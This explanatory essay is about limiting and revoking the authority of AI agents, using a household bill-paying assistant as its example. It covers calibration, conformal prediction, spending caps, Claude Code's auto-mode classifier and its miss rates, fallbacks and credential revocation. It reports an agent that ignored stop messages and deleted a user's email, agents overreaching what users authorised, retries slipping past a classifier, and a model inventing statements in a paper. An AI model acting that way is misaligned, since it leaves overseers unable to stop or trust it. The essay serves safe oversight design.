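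Work with documents is closer to what a bill payer does. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested agents on 41 financial questions that they had to answer from a folder of files. GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. If it did the same with payments, it would clear the 0.96 threshold almost every time, and its mistakes would cost an average of 9 pounds per payment, while asking the user costs 2. Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated. When the folder held only relevant files, its answers rated 90 or above had an average confidence of 94.5% and were right 94.8% of the time. Its answers rated 80 to 89 were right only 65% of the time, but there were just 20 of them. The automatic grader marked some correct answers as wrong, so these figures probably overstate the overconfidence.

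A model can also decline to answer instead of giving a low confidence figure. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model answers wrongly, rather than declining or answering in part, among the questions it doesn't get right. In autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the most correct answers. A new version of a model may decline more or less often than the previous one. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and so gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones. A household may therefore need to recheck its assistant's calibration after an update.

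### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a badly calibrated confidence score into a guarantee about how often the right answer is among the options the system keeps. Ren and colleagues applied it to robots in a system called KnowNo. In one of their examples, a person asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The method works as follows:

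1. The developers collect examples of the task, 400 in KnowNo, and label the right option in each.
2. For each example they compute a score, 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option. A high score means that the model gave the right option little weight.
3. They choose an acceptable failure rate ε and sort the scores. With ε = 0.15 and 400 examples, they take the 341st smallest, because 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341. Call this score q.
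4. In a new case, the system keeps every option in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − q.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose q is 0.7 for the bill payer, so it keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.3. If its confidence is 0.55 for paying the builder's 80-pound deposit and 0.40 for paying the full 240 pounds, it keeps both options and asks the user. If its confidence is 0.90 for the deposit and 0.08 for the full amount, it keeps only the deposit option and pays that.

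With a target of 85%, the options the system keeps will include the right one in at least 85% of new cases. This is true even when the model's confidence is unreliable, because the system then keeps more options and asks for help more often. In a kitchen task with that target, the system asked for help in 67% of cases when it used Google's PaLM 2 and in 86% when it used the weaker GPT-3.5. In a sorting task with real objects and a target of 75%, the robot succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help, but it needed help at some point in 92% of trials.

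The guarantee covers all cases together, including those where the robot asks. If it asks in half of them and all the failures are in the other half, an overall failure rate of 15% means it is wrong in 30% of the cases where it acts alone. The cost rule needs the second figure. The guarantee also counts a wrong 15-pound water bill and a wrong 5,000-pound transfer as one failure each.

It fails when conditions change, because q comes from old cases. If a household starts to receive invoices in another language, the model may give the correct option less weight than before. The correct option then falls below the cut-off more often, and the calculation doesn't show this. A fraudster who has learned what the assistant usually accepts changes the conditions on purpose.

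Long tasks break the assumptions in another way, because each action affects what the robot sees next, so the steps are not independent. Ren and colleagues solve this by treating a whole task as one example and scoring it by the lowest confidence the model gave the right option at any step. The method still requires that new tasks resemble the old ones and that the person answers correctly when asked. The second condition fails if the user approves whatever they see.

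### Confidence during a long task

An agent that disputes a heating bill might take 20 steps, with a small chance of error at each. It therefore needs to estimate the chance of error across the whole task, and models have been poor at this.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models to predict whether agents built on the same models would succeed at 100 programming tasks. After inspecting the finished work, Gemini 3 Pro predicted an average success rate of 77%, but the actual rate was 22%. GPT-5.2 Codex predicted 73% against an actual 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% against 27%. Estimates made halfway through the tasks were no more reliable. Claude's confidence fell during 97% of tasks, but it fell by nearly as much in failures as in successes. A rule that escalated whenever confidence fell would therefore have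 interrupted successful and failed tasks alike.

Kaddour and colleagues had more success when they told the reviewing model to look for bugs instead of asking whether the work was correct. GPT's calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30. However, the search for bugs lowered its confidence in good and bad work alike, and correcting its original estimates against past outcomes instead reduced the error to 0.01. Claude's and Gemini's confidence fell more for bad work than for good work, which such a correction could not achieve, but the samples were too small to be sure of the difference.

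Training can also make a model's stated confidence more accurate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state at every step the probability that the whole task would succeed, and rewarded it according to the final outcome. On simulated household tasks, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail. It was less able to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task, which an assistant would need to do to know when to stop halfway.

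*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) sets out a rule for stopping partway through a task. A small model starts with a probability of success based on past tasks and updates it at each step by Bayes' rule, using a signal such as the spread of its token probabilities. Labelled examples show how common each signal is in successful and failed attempts. If the starting probability is 60%, the odds of success are 1.5 to 1. A signal that is twice as common in failures halves the odds to 0.75 to 1, a probability of 43%, and a second such signal lowers the probability to 27%.

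In its simple form, the rule is to hand over at step t when the probability of success is below

q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

Here q is the chance that the helper is right, γ the penalty for handing over, L the loss from a wrong answer, κ the penalty for each further step, and T − t the number of steps left. At the last step, the threshold is the same as the deferral threshold for a fallible reviewer, with q = 1 − e. It equals 0.75 in Shaikh's simulation, where q is 0.9, γ is 0.15 and L is 1.

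The simple rule compares handing over now with finishing alone, and leaves out the option of taking one more step to learn more. Shaikh's full rule includes this option by working backwards from the last step. When an extra step carries little penalty, as in the simulation, the full rule hands over early only if the probability of success has fallen below a threshold between 0.02 and 0.08. It got 96.0% of 40,000 simulated cases right and handed over 40% of them. The simple rule got 93.4% right and handed over 68%, mostly at the first step. The stronger model alone got 90.1% right, but Shaikh warns against drawing conclusions from that comparison, because the simulation assumes the stronger model is as reliable on hard cases as on easy ones.

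Shaikh also proves that, at the simple rule's threshold, the extra loss from using an estimated probability is at most L times the estimate's average error. Failures that look like successes do the most damage. When 30% of the simulated failures produced the same signals as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The small model also handed over fewer cases, 37% instead of 47%, even though it needed more help.

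In a test with real models on 257 short programming tasks, the small model solved 62.3% and the larger one 80.9%. With a fixed threshold, the system handed 37% of the tasks to the larger model, on average 29% of the way through, and solved 74.7% overall. It generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model alone, while a system that waited for the small model to finish needed about 40% more. This was a single run with one pair of models, and it did not test the full rule.

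Shaikh's system defers to a stronger model rather than a person. The stronger model replies at once, whereas a user may take two days, but it has no information about which sum the user meant to pay. Abandoning half-written code harms nobody, but an assistant that stops at step 12 may already have sent a payment at step 5. In Shaikh's check, the probabilities were least informative at the start.

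### Errors that confidence does not reveal

A system may report high confidence in a wrong answer when the situation is unfamiliar. If none of the past cases included a forged invoice, neither a corrected confidence figure nor a conformal cut-off will account for forgery.

An AI system can also misread what the user wants. In two of the problems that Khaitan and colleagues excluded, the model answered the question as written but not the one the mathematicians had meant. The wording of one problem allowed a quantity to be zero, which made the equation trivial. Similarly, an assistant might pay the 240 pounds on a builder's quote when the user had agreed on 200 by phone. Its confidence that 240 matches the quote is justified, but it doesn't show that 240 is what the user wants to pay.

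Developers can therefore use signals that don't depend on the model's self-reported confidence. The simplest is the length of the job. Hathidara found that the number of steps so far and the length of the output predicted success at least as well as the trained model's confidence in two of three environments. An assistant could hand back any job that runs unusually long, but this doesn't help at the first step, when every job is the same length. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) feeds features of the whole run into a simple separate model. This model needs labelled examples, but a version trained on varied tasks had the lowest calibration error on unfamiliar ones.

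Shaikh suggests comparing the answers of different models. If they disagree, the system has good reason to ask the user, but agreement only weakly justifies acting. Kaddour and colleagues tested three models, and on 87% of tasks all three made the same prediction before work began. Only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Sánchez likewise found that models from six companies tended to fail on the same questions, though the strength of this pattern depended on the grading.

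Software can also require evidence for an AI system's claims. Sánchez proposes that each claim come with a "receipt", a pointer to a source that others can open and check. While helping with the paper, Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables alongside three invented statements about the study's design, with no obvious difference in tone. Sánchez has not tested whether receipts improve accuracy. For a payment, though, the check is easy to define. The account number must match one the household has paid before, and if it doesn't, the assistant asks the user.

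This check would have stopped the forged plumber's invoice, which the assistant rated at 99%. It would not have stopped the builder's 240-pound payment, because the account is genuine and the phone call left no record. It also triggers a question for every honest new tradesman. At one new payee a month, those questions cost 24 pounds a year, less than half the cost of one wrong payment.

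## Reducing an AI system's authority by steps

Throttling limits what an AI system may do alone, or how fast it may act, without stopping it. For example, an assistant that can only pay a bill or ask the user about it has no good option when it is fairly sure the bill should be paid. Throttling adds options between those two.

### Ways to limit an agent without stopping it

The simplest limit is a narrower set of permissions. A household whose assistant has misread two tradesmen's invoices could stop it from paying tradesmen but still let it pay the utilities. This prevents further mistakes of that kind, however confident the assistant is, but somebody then has to pay the tradesmen themselves. An agent may also need narrower permissions when it gains freedom elsewhere. The coding agent Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which software reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's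 *permission modes*, the manual page for these settings, turning on auto mode suspends any earlier permission that would let the agent run arbitrary code, since such commands would otherwise skip the review.

A spending cap takes effect when the agent's total spending reaches a limit, and a rate cap takes effect when the agent has acted too often in a given period. Neither depends on the agent's confidence, so both still work when the agent is confident but wrong. A cap of 300 pounds a day limits a day's losses to that amount, while a cap of five payments a day gives the user time to notice a fault before it affects every bill. Caps also delay legitimate payments, such as a 900-pound boiler repair or the sixth bill due on the first of the month.

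When a task includes an irreversible step, the agent can do the reversible parts first. For example, it might read and match all of the month's invoices before paying any, so that if the tenth duplicates the first, it can still change how it handles the first. This takes longer, and some tasks don't allow it, as when a builder won't set a date until the deposit arrives.

An agent can also prepare an action and leave the user to carry it out. Claude Code's plan mode is similar. The agent reads files and writes a plan, but normally cannot edit anything until the user approves it. Users can prevent any mistake they notice in a draft, but they have to spend time reading it. They seem to read plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action, though a plan also contains more to disagree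 with.

With a waiting period, the action takes effect after a delay unless somebody cancels it. This suits a payment that is probably right, or the first payment to a new account. It takes less of the user's time than a draft, but it does not protect a user who doesn't check during the delay. It also makes a bill late if the payment is due the same day.

Finally, the user can require approval for specific kinds of action. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule makes the agent request approval before running a particular command, and a "deny" rule blocks the command in every mode. Both rules apply regardless of the agent's confidence. The user has to answer each approval request, and a rule covers only the actions its author thought of. For example, a rule about payments might not stop the agent from raising the amount of a standing order.

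### A bill payer that slows down as it becomes less sure

Suppose a wrong payment still costs 50 pounds, an open question still costs 2 pounds, and the user's answer is always right. The assistant can now also schedule a payment for the next evening and notify the user, who spends 20 pence worth of time on the message and catches four in five mistakes. Or it can draft the payment for the user to check and send, in which case the user spends 1 pound's worth of time and misses one mistake in 25. If p is the probability that the payment is right, the expected costs in pounds are as follows.

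| What the assistant does | Expected cost | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|
| Pays at once | 50(1 − p) | above 0.995 |
| Schedules the payment and notifies the user | 0.20 + 10(1 − p) | 0.90 to 0.995 |
| Drafts the payment for the user to send | 1 + 2(1 − p) | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| Asks an open question | 2 | below 0.50 |

The assistant is 99.8% sure of an electricity bill that matches the last three years of bills, so it pays it. It is 97% sure of a water bill that is a little higher than usual, so it schedules the payment. It is 80% sure of an invoice from a new tradesman, so it drafts the payment. If an invoice could be for any of three jobs and the assistant is only 40% sure which, it asks the user, because a draft would probably be wrong.

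The middle steps save the most money near the old threshold of 0.96, where scheduling a payment costs 60 pence on average instead of 2 pounds. They also make overconfidence less expensive. The assistant that rated a payment at 0.96 when the true figure was 0.91 would now schedule it, which is also the right step at 0.91. The average cost would fall from 4.50 pounds to 1.10. Even the forged plumber's invoice, which the assistant rated at 0.99, would wait until the next evening, giving the household a chance to spot it.

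These thresholds depend on the user reading the notifications. If the user catches only one mistake in five, scheduling is cheapest only when p is between about 0.979 and 0.98, and the assistant should draft almost everything it doesn't pay immediately. The thresholds also rise with the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs 5,000 pounds and the catch rates are the original ones, the assistant should ask whenever p is below 0.995.

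### Auto mode in Claude Code

Auto mode is a deployed system with graded authority. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes three tiers of action:

1. Actions that change nothing, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without review. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them later in the project's version history.
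3. Everything else, including shell commands and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each action.

The classifier first makes a quick decision to allow or block an action, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the action, it checks again using step-by-step reasoning. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot sway it towards approval. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

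Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work and on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Adding the second look reduced the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of overreaching actions missed to 17%, or about 9 of the 52. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

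In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. A household assistant would make the same mistake if it treated approval of the plumber's last invoice as approval of the next one.

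Vague requests make consent harder to judge. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the overreaching actions. Its classifier never saw 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something, because they were edits to project files. Among the 160 it did review, it missed 70.3% of the overreaching actions and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17%, and Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the different tasks. Their figures are probably a poor guide to ordinary use, but a better guide to what happens when a user gives a careless instruction.

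The unreviewed edits sometimes had the same effect as commands the classifier would have checked. A limit should therefore apply to an action's effect, whichever tool the agent uses. For a household, this is another reason to set the spending cap at the bank.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier and made auto mode the default. In August 2026, it reported that auto mode had blocked 89% of 1,053 planted dangerous commands, far more than human testers did. It also reported that auto mode's miss rate on synthetic cases built to expose its failures had fallen from 12% to 7%. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so these results don't show whether the classifier has become better at judging ambiguous consent. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

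If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This limit matters because the classifier misses some actions, so an agent that keeps trying may eventually get one through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that tried five versions of a forbidden action would succeed 61% of the time. Pausing after three blocks lowers this to 43%.

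Harmless work should rarely reach the total limit of 20 blocks, because at a block rate of 0.4% that would take about 5,000 actions. But according to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, so a pause often indicates poor configuration rather than a misbehaving agent.

In the March design, Claude Code ended the run at this point if no user was present to ask. According to the current manual, it refuses the blocked action and the agent keeps working. This lets a long job continue, but leaves only the classifier to stop an agent that keeps trying. If the classifier gives no verdict, Claude Code usually refuses the action.

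Auto mode helps less when it is unclear what the user wants. It encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so the agent may do the wrong thing without exceeding its authority.

### When nobody answers

A fallback state is what a system does when it isn't allowed to act and nobody has answered its request for a decision. For the bill-paying system, leaving a bill unpaid is a sensible fallback when the invoice comes from an unknown company. It is riskier for home insurance, because the household could lose far more if the policy lapses than the 50 pounds a wrong payment costs.

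Microsoft's design guidance for AI products suggests that a system too uncertain to act should switch to a simpler automated method or hand over to a person. For example, an assistant that handles a user's insurance might simply renew with last year's insurer if the price has risen by no more than 10%. The user has to authorise this beforehand, since the assistant will need it only when the user is away. The guidance also warns of handovers that come too late, or that leave people unsure how to take over and what to do next.

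Automated driving has rules for this problem because a car on a motorway cannot simply stop whenever its system is uncertain. UN Regulation No. 157, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers cars that drive themselves on motorways but may need the driver to take over. The car must keep driving while it requests a takeover, and must make the request more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", usually no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It turns on the hazard lights, slows at no more than 4 metres per second squared in normal conditions, and stops where the risk is lowest in the circumstances. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre at once.

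At the top permitted speed of 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in those 10 seconds and another 160 while braking, so it must drive safely for about half a kilometre after asking for help. If it knows in advance that it will need the driver, for example because the motorway is about to end, it must ask early enough to stop before that point. It also monitors whether the driver is available, so that it can detect an absence before it needs an answer. An AI system that pays bills could similarly ask on Monday about a bill due on Friday, and ask sooner if the calendar shows that the user will be on a flight.

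The regulation also gives the car more authority if it has a better fallback. The car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the fallback manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. A household could apply the same principle by letting an AI system make larger payments only from an account whose bank holds them for a day.

Microsoft's advice conflicts with the regulation by accepting that users may not notice a switch to a simpler system if the difference is small. Under the regulation, when automated driving switches off, the car may not switch automatically to another function that keeps steering or driving it, although emergency braking stays on. The stricter rule seems better when a person is taking back control, because they need to know that they have it.

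A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how a fallback to human staff can fail. The robotaxi company Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights successfully, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up. Cars stood waiting in junctions and traffic lanes, and some blocked other robotaxis. Axios points out that hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency vehicles in an earthquake or a fire.

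Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues for a minimum standard for a "minimal risk condition", the state a car should reach when it cannot continue. On this view, a car has not reached that state if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. Smith also suspects that companies manage the queue of requests badly. Even a modest shortage of staff causes long delays. If staff can answer 60 requests an hour and 90 arrive, then after two hours a new request waits an hour. Requests from AI agents can also bunch together. For example, a change in one supplier's invoices could make all of a company's purchasing agents send requests on the same morning.

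Waymo eventually had its cars pull over and park, Smart Cities Dive reported, and said it would update them to cross dark junctions more decisively. Parking improved the fallback, and the update would give the cars more authority so that they needed the fallback less often. Giving a system more authority is reasonable when it has a good record in the situation, as the 7,000 crossings suggest Waymo's cars had, and when waiting is itself dangerous.

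Regulators have not settled what counts as a good place for an automated car to stop. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a draft on new global rules for automated driving, lists stopping in the lane as a possible end state, alongside stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and parking nearby. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from an engineering association, notes that the text does not require manufacturers to report when a car reaches its fallback state in an unsafe place. A record of fallbacks is less useful if it counts every stop as a success. A household's log should likewise include the late fees and lapsed policies that followed when the assistant did nothing.

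### Giving authority back

After a minimum risk manoeuvre, the car's automated driving switches off. The car may not move away without manual input, and the driver can turn the system back on only after restarting the engine and if the car passes a self-check. Claude Code requires much less, since after repeated blocks, auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the action it asks about. That approval shows that the user wants this action, but it is weak evidence that they will want the next 20 actions. This looser rule is easier to defend where most pauses come from a classifier that lacks information and the user can undo the agent's work, but it would be a poor rule for payments.

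In both systems, a person decides when to restore authority. Claude Code also applies this to limits that users state in conversation. If a user tells the agent to wait for a review before it releases new code, only the user can lift that limit, even if the agent judges that the review has happened. The classifier finds such limits by rereading the conversation, so it can lose one when the software condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for users who need a guarantee.

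A household could let its assistant lower its own authority whenever it is uncertain, but never raise it again. Otherwise, an assistant that lost authority because it was overconfident would rely on the same faulty confidence to get it back.

The evidence needed to restore an assistant's authority depends on why the user reduced it. If the bank's records were unavailable for a day, the assistant can have its authority back once they return. If it misread invoices, the household needs to see it read invoices correctly. The household can get this evidence by having the assistant draft payments and checking each one before it goes out, but not by stopping the assistant altogether. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 4%, the household needs 74 correct drafts in a row, which takes almost four months at 20 bills a month.

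A shorter test risks moving authority back and forth by chance. Suppose the assistant may pay tradesmen on its own unless it has made two or more mistakes in its last 20 invoices. If its true accuracy is a steady 95%, it will fail this test 26% of the time, so it will keep losing and regaining its authority even though its accuracy hasn't changed. Such switching does no harm for a single bill near a threshold, where the two steps work about equally well, but it is harmful for a whole class of bills because the household may lose track of who is paying the plumber, who is then paid twice or not at all.

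Engineers avoid this with hysteresis, which uses one threshold to switch something off and a different one to switch it back on. A thermostat might start the heating at 19 degrees and stop it at 21. The household could withdraw authority after two mistakes in 20 invoices and restore it only after 40 correct drafts in a row. An assistant with 95% accuracy has a 13% chance of getting any given 40 drafts all right, and one with 99% accuracy has a 67% chance. The more accurate assistant would also rarely lose its authority, since it has a 1.7% chance of making two or more mistakes in 20 invoices.

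The 40 drafts take about 40 pounds' worth of the user's time, nearly as much as one wrong payment costs. The household can reduce this time by restoring the assistant's authority in stages. After 20 correct drafts, for example, the assistant could schedule tradesmen's payments of up to 100 pounds, giving the user a day to cancel each one, and keep drafting larger ones.

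## Making a withdrawal of authority take effect

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, wrote that an AI agent had started deleting her email and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program running on her Mac mini. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue said she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep working. Yue said the agent lost her instruction in the process.

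A screenshot shows that Yue asked the agent at 6:00 PM what it was doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 told it to stop, while it kept running commands to clear out old mail. She ran to the Mac mini. According to International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she later told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the computer.

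Compaction is Yue's own explanation, and she was not certain of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but may have missed one. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* points out that there are no public session logs and no post-mortem from the developers. Outsiders therefore can't check where the instruction disappeared, or whether the model had read the stop messages when it ran its next command.

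A later AI-generated summary from the OECD, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, puts the loss at "hundreds of emails", but the posts that Willison reproduces give no number. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly attempted to delete emails.

### Three places where a stop can act

Yue's original instruction and her stop messages had the same weakness, since both relied on the agent to read and follow them. A user can also stop an agent by ending its process (the running program) or by revoking the credentials that let it use other services.

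| Where the stop acts | Still works when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| A message to the agent | The user is away from the computer, or wants to stop only part of the work | The agent doesn't read the message in time, or doesn't obey it |
| A control that ends the process | The model ignores messages | The user can't reach the control, or the work has already moved to another machine |
| Cancelling credentials at the services | The agent is still running and out of reach | A service keeps accepting the old credential, or the action doesn't need one, such as deleting a local file |

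A message is the quickest and most precise of the three. A user can easily write "Leave the builder's invoice but pay the rest", but can't give that instruction with an off switch. CoClaw reports that OpenClaw's documentation describes plain phrases such as "stop" as ways to interrupt an agent, which makes it harder to explain why Yue's messages had no effect.

Ending the process doesn't require the model's cooperation, but a "cancel" button in the agent's software may not end everything. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents. In each, at least one kind of action could take effect after the software had reported the run as cancelled. Usually the framework had stopped waiting for a tool that was still running in the background. In three frameworks, the same action stopped properly if the developer had programmed the tool differently, a detail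 that users never see. Killing every process on the computer, as Yue did, also ends this background work, but it can't recall a request that has already left the machine.

Mail providers commonly let users cancel a program's credentials from any browser, so a user in Yue's position could do this from a phone while the agent was still running. How soon the deletions stopped would depend on how often the provider checks that access is still valid.

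None of these measures proves that the agent's authority has ended everywhere. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes what each kind of confirmation leaves open. An acknowledged cancellation shows that a service accepted or attempted the request, but the work may continue. An agent may have created scheduled jobs or passed tasks to others before its process ended. A cancelled credential may already have produced other credentials, or authorised work that a service has accepted and will not check again.

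### The steps of a withdrawal

Suppose a household discovers on Thursday evening that its bill-paying assistant has scheduled a payment to a fraudster for Friday. The assistant is also in the middle of paying the water company, and has asked another agent to read some invoices. Ending the assistant's process would leave the fraudulent payment in place, because the bank now holds it. A full withdrawal has seven steps:

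1. Authenticate the request. The software checks that it comes from somebody entitled to make it, or a stranger could stop the assistant and let the home insurance lapse. A short pause does little harm, so a tap on an unlocked phone may be enough for that, with stronger proof needed to restore authority.
2. Block new actions. This comes before any investigation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends separate "suspended" and "retired" states, so that the household can stop an agent without deleting its records.
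3. Deal with actions in progress. The household cancels Friday's payment at the bank. It lets the water payment finish if the bank has already accepted it.
4. Cancel permissions. These include access to the bank and the email account, and any credentials the assistant has given to other agents.
5. Notify outside parties. Services that keep their own copy of a permission need to know that it has ended. So does a builder who is expecting a deposit from the assistant.
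6. Undo what can be undone. The household might recall a payment or restore deleted mail. It cannot take back information, since an agent that has read 50 records may still have their contents, as Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, notes.
7. Hand over the state of the work. The household needs a list of which bills are paid, scheduled and unpaid, preferably from the bank's records and not from the assistant's memory.

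If the household ends the assistant's access to the bank before dealing with Friday's payment, the assistant can no longer cancel that payment. The household would have to cancel it directly, which is wiser anyway if it no longer trusts the assistant.

Handing over an accurate record also prevents duplicate payments. In two of the frameworks Khan tested, the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, an agent that resumed after a pause repeated the whole step it had been on, so it would resend any payment it had already made in that step.

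### Actions already in progress

Agents can start several actions at once, and pausing one may not pause the others. For example, an assistant might ask the user to approve a builder's deposit and, in the same step, email the builder that the money is on its way. Even if the user rejects the deposit, the email has already gone. Khan found this problem in all five frameworks that let users approve an action before it happens.

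Khan also ran live models on three tasks chosen to provoke the problem. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action took effect while the agent was supposedly waiting for approval. On more ordinary customer-service tasks, models tended to make changes one at a time, so the failure is probably much rarer in everyday use. But that rarity depends on the model's behavior, which may change with the next version.

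Khan's remedy is a gate outside the agent's framework that must allow every action before it takes effect. With the gate in place, no action got through during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs, and the gate added about a millisecond to each change. This works only if every tool goes through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect the email tool to it, the builder still gets the email.

The same principle applies to work that has already reached another service. In a small set of simulated runs, Zhu and Wang withdrew an agent's authority after it had scheduled an action. Neither cancelling the task nor banning new permissions prevented the action. It failed only when the service that would carry it out had its own block. These runs illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it matters.

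### Knowing that a withdrawal is complete

An app that displays "access revoked" may mean only that it has recorded the request. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a withdrawal into six stages:

1. The system that issued the permission records the withdrawal.
2. It queues a notice to other systems.
3. A receiving system acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiving system stores it.
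5. Every gateway, a checkpoint that admits or refuses the agent's calls to a tool, applies the change.
6. No further action by the agent takes effect during a set period of observation.

To show that the fourth stage isn't enough, the researchers built a network of eight gateways and two receivers, with each receiver responsible for four gateways. They then cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored every notice, but its gateways still let through all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total. After the researchers restored the connection and the gateways applied the withdrawal, no calls got through. The figure of 112 follows from how the researchers divided the calls, so it is not an estimate of how often withdrawals fail.

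In another test, Liu and colleagues withdrew permission from an AI agent that was free to choose its next step. When the withdrawal reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further calls across 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When the withdrawal didn't reach them, the agent made 344 calls and changed files or database records 145 times. Agents seem to give up fairly soon when their calls are refused, and to carry on with their task otherwise.

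A household assistant's app should therefore list which services have confirmed the change and which haven't. Zhu and Wang similarly propose three possible results: the old authority has no remaining effect, it is still active somewhere, or nobody can tell. A service that hasn't replied falls under the third result, however long the user has waited.

Some services give outsiders no way to see pending work, block it or make it expire. Zhu and Wang prove that nobody outside such a service can reliably tell whether it has nothing pending or is about to carry out a delayed action. A household that connects its assistant to one of these services will have to watch the account after withdrawing the assistant's authority.

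### How long a cancelled credential keeps working

Many services accept a credential until it expires, without checking whether the user has cancelled it. If an agent takes 30 actions a minute and has a 60-minute credential, it can take up to 1,800 actions after a withdrawal. If the withdrawal comes at a random point in the hour, the agent can take 900 on average.

Parakhin defines "velocity vulnerability" as the agent's speed multiplied by the credential's lifetime. A person who clicks twice a minute could take at most 120 actions before a one-hour credential expires, so a delay that was tolerable for people may be too long for a faster agent.

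| How the service limits the credential | Most actions after withdrawal, at 30 a minute |
|---|---|
| Expires after 60 minutes, no other check | 1,800 |
| Expires after 5 minutes | 150 |
| Expires after 50 uses | 50 |
| Service checks at every call, and learns of the withdrawal within 2 seconds | 1 |

Checking at every call is the safest of these, but each check takes time. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes the choice between this delay and short-lived credentials that the agent must keep renewing. At 30 actions a minute the delay is minor, since checks of 50 milliseconds each would add 1.5 seconds to each minute of work.

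A bigger problem arises when the system that answers the checks is down. If a service then refuses every call, it will stop legitimate work, but if it accepts every call, it will ignore withdrawals. For payments, refusing is usually better if the household has another way to pay urgent bills. The check must also use current information. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the gateways that let calls through relied on an out-of-date local copy of the agent's permission.

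Limiting the number of uses caps how many actions an agent can take after a withdrawal, however fast it acts. Parakhin simulated an agent that took 100 actions per unit of time. After a withdrawal, it took 6,000 more actions with a credential that expired after 60 units, 2,400 when it rechecked its permission every 23 units, and 500 when the system broadcast the withdrawal and the message arrived 5 units later. With a limit of 50 uses, it took 50. These results match Parakhin's formulas exactly because the simulation makes the same assumptions, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't show how real services behave.

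The advantage disappears with slower agents. In a second simulation, ten agents in a three-level chain each acted about once every two units of time, and all four methods allowed an average of 15 to 35 actions after the withdrawal. For a household assistant that makes 20 payments a month, a limit of 50 uses would be worse than an hourly expiry, because the credential would last two and a half months. A credential that expires after 50 uses or 60 minutes, whichever comes first, suits both fast and slow agents.

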